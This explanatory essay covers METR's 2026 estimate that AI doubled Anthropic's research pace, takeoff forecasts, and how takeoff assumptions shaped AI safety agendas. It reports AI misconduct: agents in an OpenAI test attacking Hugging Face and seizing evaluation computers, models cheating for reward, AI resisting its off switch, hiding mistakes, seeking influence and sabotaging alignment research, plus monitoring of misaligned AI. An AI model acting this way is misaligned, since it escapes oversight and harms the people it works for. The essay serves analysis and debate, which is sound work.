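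They could see test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staffing records and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and did so in a few cases.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

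The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the central finding that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of doing the calculation give different answers:

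| Estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when the Mythos model arrived and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace look more likely.

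The confidence interval makes the result look more precise than it is. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Different assumptions about difficulty produce the range from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

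The figure of 1.4 is also hard to interpret. One possible explanation from METR, reported in Bot Mutiny, is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, in which case adding their models may distort the comparison. These explanations have opposite implications, and METR didn't choose between them.

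Even a correct figure could mislead. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is only a return to normal. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the tests consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Faster progress on them may therefore not mean faster progress at complex work. But AI may soon take over more of the research, which would increase the pace further.

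### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

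His reason is plausible, but it's also convenient for the company. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and investors tend to like hearing that a company is improving its product twice as fast. METR's independence is some protection against exaggeration, but it would be better if others could check the work.

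Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is uncertain, because METR's staff say that much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations, and they disagreed among themselves about the conclusion.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI doing research. METR is confident that computing power for training doesn't explain the change, because it kept growing but no faster than before. Hiring is a possible cause, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor.

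METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI contributes a bit under 40% of the company's present progress. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

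Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered with emoji reactions, and it's hard to say how long last week's work would have taken without AI.

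Even a true twelvefold gain for each person wouldn't make the company twelve times as fast. An engineer may set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for the result. If researchers get in one another's way as much as in the example from Ord's model, twelve times as much effort makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Some of the extra work also has little value. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program. They now try far more of their ideas, but the ones they used to skip were presumably less promising.

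Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this figure "almost certainly" overstated the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that the eightfold increase in code meant each researcher was getting more than twice as much done, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He wrote that others at METR disagreed with him. A simplified version of such a calculation shows why the gain in output is much smaller than eightfold. Suppose coding contributes a third of a researcher's output and other work the rest. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose,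 the real gain in code is fourfold, and output rises by only about 60%.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from Claude helping with the other 74%. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though they also described early signs that it would soon contribute more by itself.

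### When Anthropic's own estimates reached two

Anthropic's public estimates rose quickly. Brinsa reports that in August the company said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Mowshowitz, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. The estimate for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7 times.

Brinsa describes a less definite private version of the August report. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

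The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions when AI speeds up its research enough. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

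An early warning is of little use if it arrives after the event. With progress at twice its old rate, a three-month delay between reaching a threshold and telling the public now covers as much progress as six months used to.

### Why a doubling isn't yet an explosion

If Anthropic keeps going at twice its old pace, it will make ten years of progress in five years, or in about two and a half if the pace doubles again every year. Only the second case looks like an intelligence explosion, and a single change of pace isn't enough to tell which case Anthropic is in.

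It can't establish the value of *r* either. The formula assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed, but at Anthropic people still direct most of the research, and the company is hiring staff and adding chips. Developers haven't yet handed over all the work that AI can speed up, so AI could double the pace in these conditions even if *r* were well below 1, though the gains would fade once they had done so.

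An earlier acceleration in AI progress shows why caution is sensible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted different curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the measures had sped up, including Epoch's index and the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Two straight lines with different slopes predicted the results best, ahead of a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper and is what an intelligence explosion should look like. Progress had moved from one steady rate to a faster one, seemingly because companies had begun to train reasoning models.

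Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 could be another change of this kind, caused by a new method or a first round of useful coding agents. Further speedups would then need further discoveries. But AI that helps with research is itself a product of research, unlike most earlier causes of faster progress, so the pace is more likely to rise again.

METR's staff looked for anything that would prevent this over the next twelve months and found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, training, experiments or data. They aren't confident, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. Anthropic removed the details. Still, the finding weakens the case that a shortage of chips for experiments will stop the feedback soon.

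Results from 2027 should help settle whether AI's contribution is compounding. If it is, Anthropic's scores should rise faster than in 2026 without a matching jump in chips or staff. If the pace stays near twice the old rate while Claude leads more and more of the research, the bottlenecks or the falling returns are offsetting its added contribution.

### Forecasts in November 2026

Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, including some who study the subject professionally. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz hardly changed his view, because he thought the AI companies had been saying much the same for months. He put progress several months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027.

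He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research, as measured by the company, keeps rising as it has, Claude will lead most of that research by the middle of 2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The end-of-year projection is the least reliable, because people first hand over the work that AI can do most easily, and the remaining tasks may take much longer to automate than the trend implies.

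Christiano's forecast is the most striking because he had argued for a gradual takeoff. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gave about a one in three chance that AI developers would have superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. He meant systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover within that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

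Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. His position may give him information others lack, but it also ties him to one of the companies he was discussing. Based on his forecast, he said AI companies should pause work on better algorithms, a recommendation that doesn't obviously serve OpenAI's commercial interests.

Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, was even more confident. In his discussion with Erdil, published on 27 November, he said it was slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected progress to be much faster after that, and thought today's weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, would disappear fairly quickly. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion within the next few years at more than 50%.

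Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20% over three years. Patel, introducing the discussion, rounded this to about 20% before 2029 and gave 2040 as Erdil's median date for full automation. Christiano's figure for one year is higher than Erdil's for three, but Christiano assumed that nobody slows down.

Erdil expects a lot from AI despite his later date. He thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. Even if both happen, he could still doubt that software can improve itself a thousandfold on the same chips. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he had thought, and neither considers a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion small enough to ignore.

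These are personal judgements by people who have thought about the subject for years, and they aren't independent. The forecasters read the same report, talk to one another and rely on much of the same evidence, from a few companies. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the acceleration, several of them will have been wrong for the same reason.

### What a takeoff in 2027 would be called

One can now apply Christiano's 2018 test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, to his own forecast. At its ordinary rate of about 3% a year, the world economy grows by only about 13% in four years, so no such doubling is close. Suppose growth stays at 3% until the end of 2026 and then jumps. The table gives the growth the world would need in every year after that to complete a four-year doubling:

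| Four-year period | Years of rapid growth in the period | Growth needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2027 | 1 | 83% |
| 2025 to 2028 | 2 | 37% |
| 2026 to 2029 | 3 | 25% |
| 2027 to 2030 | 4 | 19% |

If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, because the economy would have had no time for a slower doubling first. In 2018 he expected weaker systems to transform the economy because companies would sell them as soon as they were worth the cost. Companies have sold them, but in November Patel asked him why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress in AI had doubled.

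The answer changes if the economy responds slowly. Superintelligence might arrive in 2027 but need several years to build robots and factories. World output could then grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028, and double in a single year only after that. By Christiano's measure this would be a slow takeoff, even though the strongest systems had arrived before weaker ones transformed the world. Kokotajlo pointed out this problem with using output to measure takeoff in 2020.

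Other measures of takeoff would classify the same events differently. Davidson counts from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. If AI reached that point during 2026 and could do all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, takeoff would have taken between one and two years, shorter than his median of three but well within his range. Bostrom counts from human-level AI to superintelligence, so he would call the takeoff moderate if that step took several months.

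None of this would require a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In 2021 Christiano expected AI to double the productivity of AI research repeatedly, and faster each time. METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly the first of those doublings, though it covers one company and tasks with clear answers. If the other doublings follow on his schedule, he will have been right that AI's abilities would rise without a sudden jump, but wrong that the world economy would first double over four years.

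## 2014 to 2026: How takeoff assumptions shaped research agendas

Takeoff forecasts affect AI safety research mainly by implying how much people can learn before the most dangerous systems exist. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, researchers have to solve the main problems beforehand, with nothing comparable to study. If it lasts years, they can experiment on weaker systems, and companies and governments have a chance to react when something goes wrong.

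### Solving the problem in theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's employer, planned largely for a fast takeoff. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build a superintelligent system that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to state good goals formally, and how to ensure the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They retitled a revised version *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the name for this kind of research.

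Soares and Fallenstein didn't trust testing to answer these questions. In an experiment they cite, a program used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up a signal from nearby computers. A superintelligence might find much stranger solutions, and might find them only once it was in use outside the laboratory.

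MIRI wanted a description of ideal reasoning and decision-making, so that people could judge whether a practical AI was a good approximation of it. Its model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because a position, unlike a sum, doesn't determine the next step. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to its end and working backwards. No computer can finish that search, but programmers can design shortcuts that approximate it.

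One of the open problems is how to give an AI the right incentives about its off switch. If the AI values finishing its task at 10 and shutting down on request at 0, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch. If it values shutting down at 20, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If it values both at 10, it is indifferent between them, but it has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and Fallenstein knew of a more refined version of this last approach and considered it only a partial solution.

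I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion influenced which problems Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein chose for their 2014 research agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests." They expected AI systems to do much of the later research, so they argued that people should concentrate on work that couldn't safely be handed over. Almost any AI system has a reason to improve its own vision, so people can leave computer vision to it. But if a system has a reason to deceive people, they can't rely on it to design one that doesn't.

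The agenda doesn't strictly require a fast takeoff. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be useful whether smarter-than-human AI took ten years or a hundred to arrive, though even an AI that arrives in a hundred years could improve very quickly once it is near human level. A fast takeoff makes early theory much more valuable because people may not get to repeat a failed first attempt. In a gradual takeoff, it may be more productive to wait for better systems to study. In a forum discussion titled *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader who had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable doubted that a useful theory of safety could be developed before the machines. Much of the theory may never apply if AI works very differently from an ideal reasoner, a risk Soares and Fallenstein accepted because they thought doing nothing was riskier.

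MIRI added a second agenda two years later, in which Taylor et al. (2016) described eight areas of research on machine learning systems. They still wanted solutions that would work for far more capable AI, so they rejected any that would fail if the AI learned a certain fact or thought of a certain plan.

### Starting from machine learning

In November 2016, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should probably focus mostly on what he called "prosaic" AI. This is human-level AI that developers build by extending methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He put the chance that developers would build AI this way at more than 10%. He pictured such a system running a company for profit. Ordinary laws could restrain it while it was weak, but a stronger system might influence the laws and escape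 its owners' control.

He didn't think uncertainty about the details was a good reason to wait. If each possible AI design needed a completely different solution, and the most likely design had a 25% chance of being used, researchers working on it now would have that same chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make them at most four times as productive. And if the problem couldn't be solved, people would need to know early, because they would have to agree not to build such systems.

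Christiano's argument doesn't depend on gradual takeoff, because developers could extend familiar methods until AI automated AI research, and a fast takeoff could follow. But if AI is prosaic and takeoff is also gradual, researchers can study early versions of the dangerous systems and have time to use what they learn.

Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described five practical problems behind accidents in machine learning. These included how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects or earning its reward by cheating. Researchers could work on both problems with the systems they had, whatever they believed about superintelligence.

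Christiano later helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method helped make ChatGPT possible and is probably the best-known success of this approach. It also helped turn language models into a large industry, so safety research on real systems can speed up the takeoff researchers are trying to prepare for.

### Who will do the work

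In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that the speed of takeoff also affects who will do safety research. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it already is, so people already worried about extinction will have to do most of the safety work. If takeoff is gradual, many of the faults of dangerous systems will appear first in commercial ones, and companies will pay people to fix them. In that case, early researchers should look for work that companies won't do.

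He gave the example of using AI to help people judge AI's answers. He had once seen this as a clever proposal that companies would need to be persuaded to adopt. By 2022 he expected them to do a simple version of it anyway, because anyone who has a useful assistant will use it. He thought research was still useful for finding where the simple version would stop working.

Critics replied that companies fix only the faults they can see. A model trained on people's approval may learn to hide its mistakes, so complaints would stop while the problem remained. Shlegeris thought people would notice slightly misaligned systems once they used them every day, and that small disasters would make the danger more obvious. Another critic imagined engineers correcting a driverless car with a thousand small patches, none of which would help with a different kind of AI. Research that began only when faults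 appeared would also finish too late if takeoff lasted five years and the research took six.

The discussion also raised a real test case, bias in machine learning. One participant suggested that concern about it had become a consensus in about five years. The critic replied that agreeing something is a problem is much easier than solving it. Bridge builders must all follow established rules, while people working on bias still disagreed about what the rules should be. The critic mentioned the COMPAS dispute, in which people kept citing ProPublica's findings without mentioning the proof that a score can't satisfy every definition of fairness.

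The record partly supports both views. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru tested soon cut their error rates, but nine years after ProPublica's article, Karvonen and Marks still found bias in realistic hiring tests. Companies can quickly fix a fault that somebody has measured and nobody wants to keep, but they are slower when the fault appears only in use or when fixing it means choosing whose interests come first. An AI that conceals its aims would be one of the harder cases. A gradual takeoff gives people time to learn from such failures, but they might not use it.

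### DeepMind's stated assumptions

Most research plans don't state the forecast behind them, but Google DeepMind listed its assumptions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It discusses what would happen if the first or last assumption in this table were wrong. The other entries in the final column are inferences.

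| Assumption | What DeepMind does as a result | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods continue | Develops safeguards for systems based on learning and search | If progress stalls, there is less need for them; if a new method takes over, many may not work |
| No human ceiling | Uses AI to help people supervise AI | People could judge each answer without as much help |
| Arrival dates are uncertain | Favours safeguards it can add at any time | If AI is far off, slower and deeper research deserved more effort |
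| AI may speed up AI research | Plans to speed up safety research with AI too | Automating safety research is less urgent |
| Approximate continuity | Prepares for foreseeable abilities and postpones other risks | A dangerous ability could arrive before its safeguard |

DeepMind's researchers say they looked for a principled argument that AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable humans, and found none. If there is no such ceiling, people will eventually be unable to tell good work by an AI from bad. They propose "amplified oversight", in which, for example, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one slips in a subtle error, the other has a reason to expose it. DeepMind thinks this could work for systems moderately more capable than their overseers, even if it would fail with superintelligence.

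If AI did level off at human ability, some of this effort would be unnecessary, though people would still need help checking the work of the millions of copies Karnofsky described. It would be worse for a company to count on a plateau and be wrong, because it would then have no way of supervising its own systems.

Approximate continuity means that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily over time. If AI multiplied research effort tenfold in a month, ability could jump within that month without violating the assumption. DeepMind can also tolerate some surprises, as long as they are rare, affect only a narrow skill, and don't take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step.

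DeepMind's review of the evidence found few jumps of that size. Sudden gains on individual tasks were usually no more than 50 percentage points. In two exceptions, models went from guessing to scoring above 90% after training computation increased roughly tenfold or more. The scoring method may also cause some jumps. If an answer has ten steps and counts only when all ten are right, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 90% as accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%. DeepMind acknowledges that this is limited comfort, because users often need the whole answer to be right.

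A model's ability can also jump after training ends. DeepMind warned that people outside the company might find a better way to use a model already on sale. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the choice of harness.

Continuity also gives DeepMind a reason to postpone work on some risks until researchers know more about them. One is "goal drift", in which an AI learns so much while it works that its aims change after training. In April 2025 DeepMind thought models were still too poor at learning on the job for this to be pressing. It cited Chollet's ARC puzzles as a test of that skill and recommended watching for improvement. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is a good reason to reconsider the postponement, though it isn't conclusive.

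DeepMind and MIRI differ most over delegation. DeepMind expects AI eventually to do most safety research, with each aligned generation helping to align the next. This could keep safety research from falling behind capabilities research. Suppose a safeguard needs two years of research at today's pace, and the ability it guards against is three years away. If AI makes both safety and capabilities research four times as fast, the safeguard is ready in six months and the ability arrives in nine. If safety research only doubles in speed, the safeguard takes a year and is ready three months after the ability arrives.

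The first AI systems used for alignment research still have to be trustworthy. DeepMind accepts that monitoring and restricting a misaligned AI might prevent severe harm but fail to make it do its best alignment research, and that sabotage of this research would be hard to detect. MIRI gives a similar reason for studying alignment before delegating it to AI. DeepMind left agent foundations out of its plan but called it a longer-term bet worth funding.

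### Catastrophe without a jump

A gradual takeoff has its own dangers, and Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two. In one, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but what they really care about is harder to measure. A police force might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, or an investor might grow rich on paper while losing control of the assets. Most people are better off at first, but later the systems running the economy are too complicated for anyone to understand or correct.

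In the other scenario, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence. They behave well because good behaviour earns them more responsibility. Then a war or a large cyberattack disrupts society, many systems misbehave at once, and people can't take back control. This collapse could be sudden, even after decades of gradual progress. Preventing it would require ways to detect hidden aims while the systems still seem helpful.

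Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any hostile AI. Companies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces these, companies and governments have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, if a government taxes all income at the same rate, workers who earn two-thirds of national income pay two-thirds of the tax. If their share falls to 9%, as in the example based on Korinek and Suh's model, the government depends on the owners of machines for the other 91%.

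This overlaps with research on inequality, and Kulveit and colleagues build partly on earlier work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Brynjolfsson's concern about workers' bargaining power and Trammell and Patel's concern about ownership are parts of the same problem. But a fairer distribution of income might not be enough if people had no influence over the institutions paying them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way widespread use of AI could eliminate jobs and leave people unable to afford basic needs. No single system causes this harm, so much of the prevention has to happen after companies release AI, in how society adopts it and supports people without work. Kulveit and colleagues also call for better data, regulation and international coordination. DeepMind left gradual disempowerment out of its plan because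 the problem needs a different approach, so people could lose their influence even if every safeguard in the plan worked.

A human-level plateau wouldn't prevent this either, since AI only has to be good and cheap enough to replace people. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose control. The objection has some force, since riots or a financial collapse could stop the investment and chip production that AI needs. It is weaker against Kasirzadeh's scenario, much of which could happen with modest further progress.

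### Dividing the effort

Nobody knows which takeoff to prepare for, so funders have to weigh both. Suppose agenda A, perhaps a theory of trustworthy AI, is worth 10 in a fast takeoff and 1 in a gradual one. Agenda B, perhaps experiments on current systems, is worth 2 in a fast takeoff and 6 in a gradual one. If *p* is the chance of a fast takeoff, then

value of A = 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

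value of B = 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 5/13, or about 38%.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 33% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 38% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Christiano once put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three. At that probability, B is slightly better than A, although A would be far more useful if a fast takeoff happened. Someone who thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely can still reasonably choose A if they put the chance of a fast one above 38%.

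That comparison assumes all the money goes to one agenda. Usually the first researchers in a field take the most promising problems, and later ones add less. If four times the money produces only twice the results, the best plan at a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff gives about 42% of the budget to A and 58% to B. That split is worth 6.1, compared with 4.7 for spending everything on B. Even at a 10% chance, the best plan still gives A about a tenth of the money.

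Some work is useful in either case, perhaps including protecting AI models from theft and researching how to detect deception. An agenda worth 5 either way would beat both A and B if the chance of a fast takeoff were between 25% and 44%. Theory is also a candidate for early funding because it can take decades, while some experiments have to wait for better systems.

The scores are invented. A real funder's scores would also be guesses, and they would probably favor the agenda the funder already liked. The calculation also leaves out reasons that don't depend on a forecast, such as justice for people AI is harming now. But it shows why a field can sensibly support approaches that seem to contradict each other. Christiano himself now leads the Alignment Research Center, which, according to Christiano and Wiblin, is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

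### Proposals in late 2026

In three public lectures in November 2026, Christiano explained why he thought a backup might be necessary. Christiano and Wiblin published the lectures with a warning that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thought there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a takeover would be about as likely as not. He stressed that no quantitative model or historical record supports such an estimate.

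Christiano also pointed to a recent failure of the kind people hoped to learn from in a gradual takeoff. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their evaluation. He thought the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to take full control.

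In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's main proposal as pausing work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready. Better algorithms can speed up AI without any new chip factories, and they are easy to copy. Christiano fears that if companies build a superintelligence and then delay using it, somebody will steal the system or the methods behind it. He therefore wants to slow down now to keep a later slowdown possible.

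*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* drew the opposite conclusion about timing, defending a view it attributed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It argued that a gradual takeoff is more likely if AI arrives soon, and that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it because people have better systems to study. If so, it could make sense to give up time before takeoff to gain time during it. This works only if people can use the extra time, which Christiano thinks weak security could prevent.

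*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that time before an intelligence explosion also lets existing AI spread through the economy and improve government decisions, though it gives more people access to AI that could help make biological weapons. Its writers thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Christiano's pause would allow this spread, since companies could keep selling their existing models.

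Enforcing a pause on developing new algorithms would be difficult because outsiders can see a data centre being built but not a new training method. METR couldn't publish much of its best evidence even though it had Anthropic's cooperation. Inspectors would need more access than METR had, and they would need it at every leading company.

Narayanan opposes broad restrictions on AI but has suggested regulating fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A rule against this wouldn't affect ordinary products and would apply to the process most likely to make takeoff fast. But it might apply too late. It wouldn't have covered the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, because people there still supervised Claude's research. A company could also avoid the rule by employing someone to approve everything the AI proposed. Regulators would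 have to test whether the people involved were making real decisions, perhaps by counting how often they rejected a proposal or changed the direction of the research.
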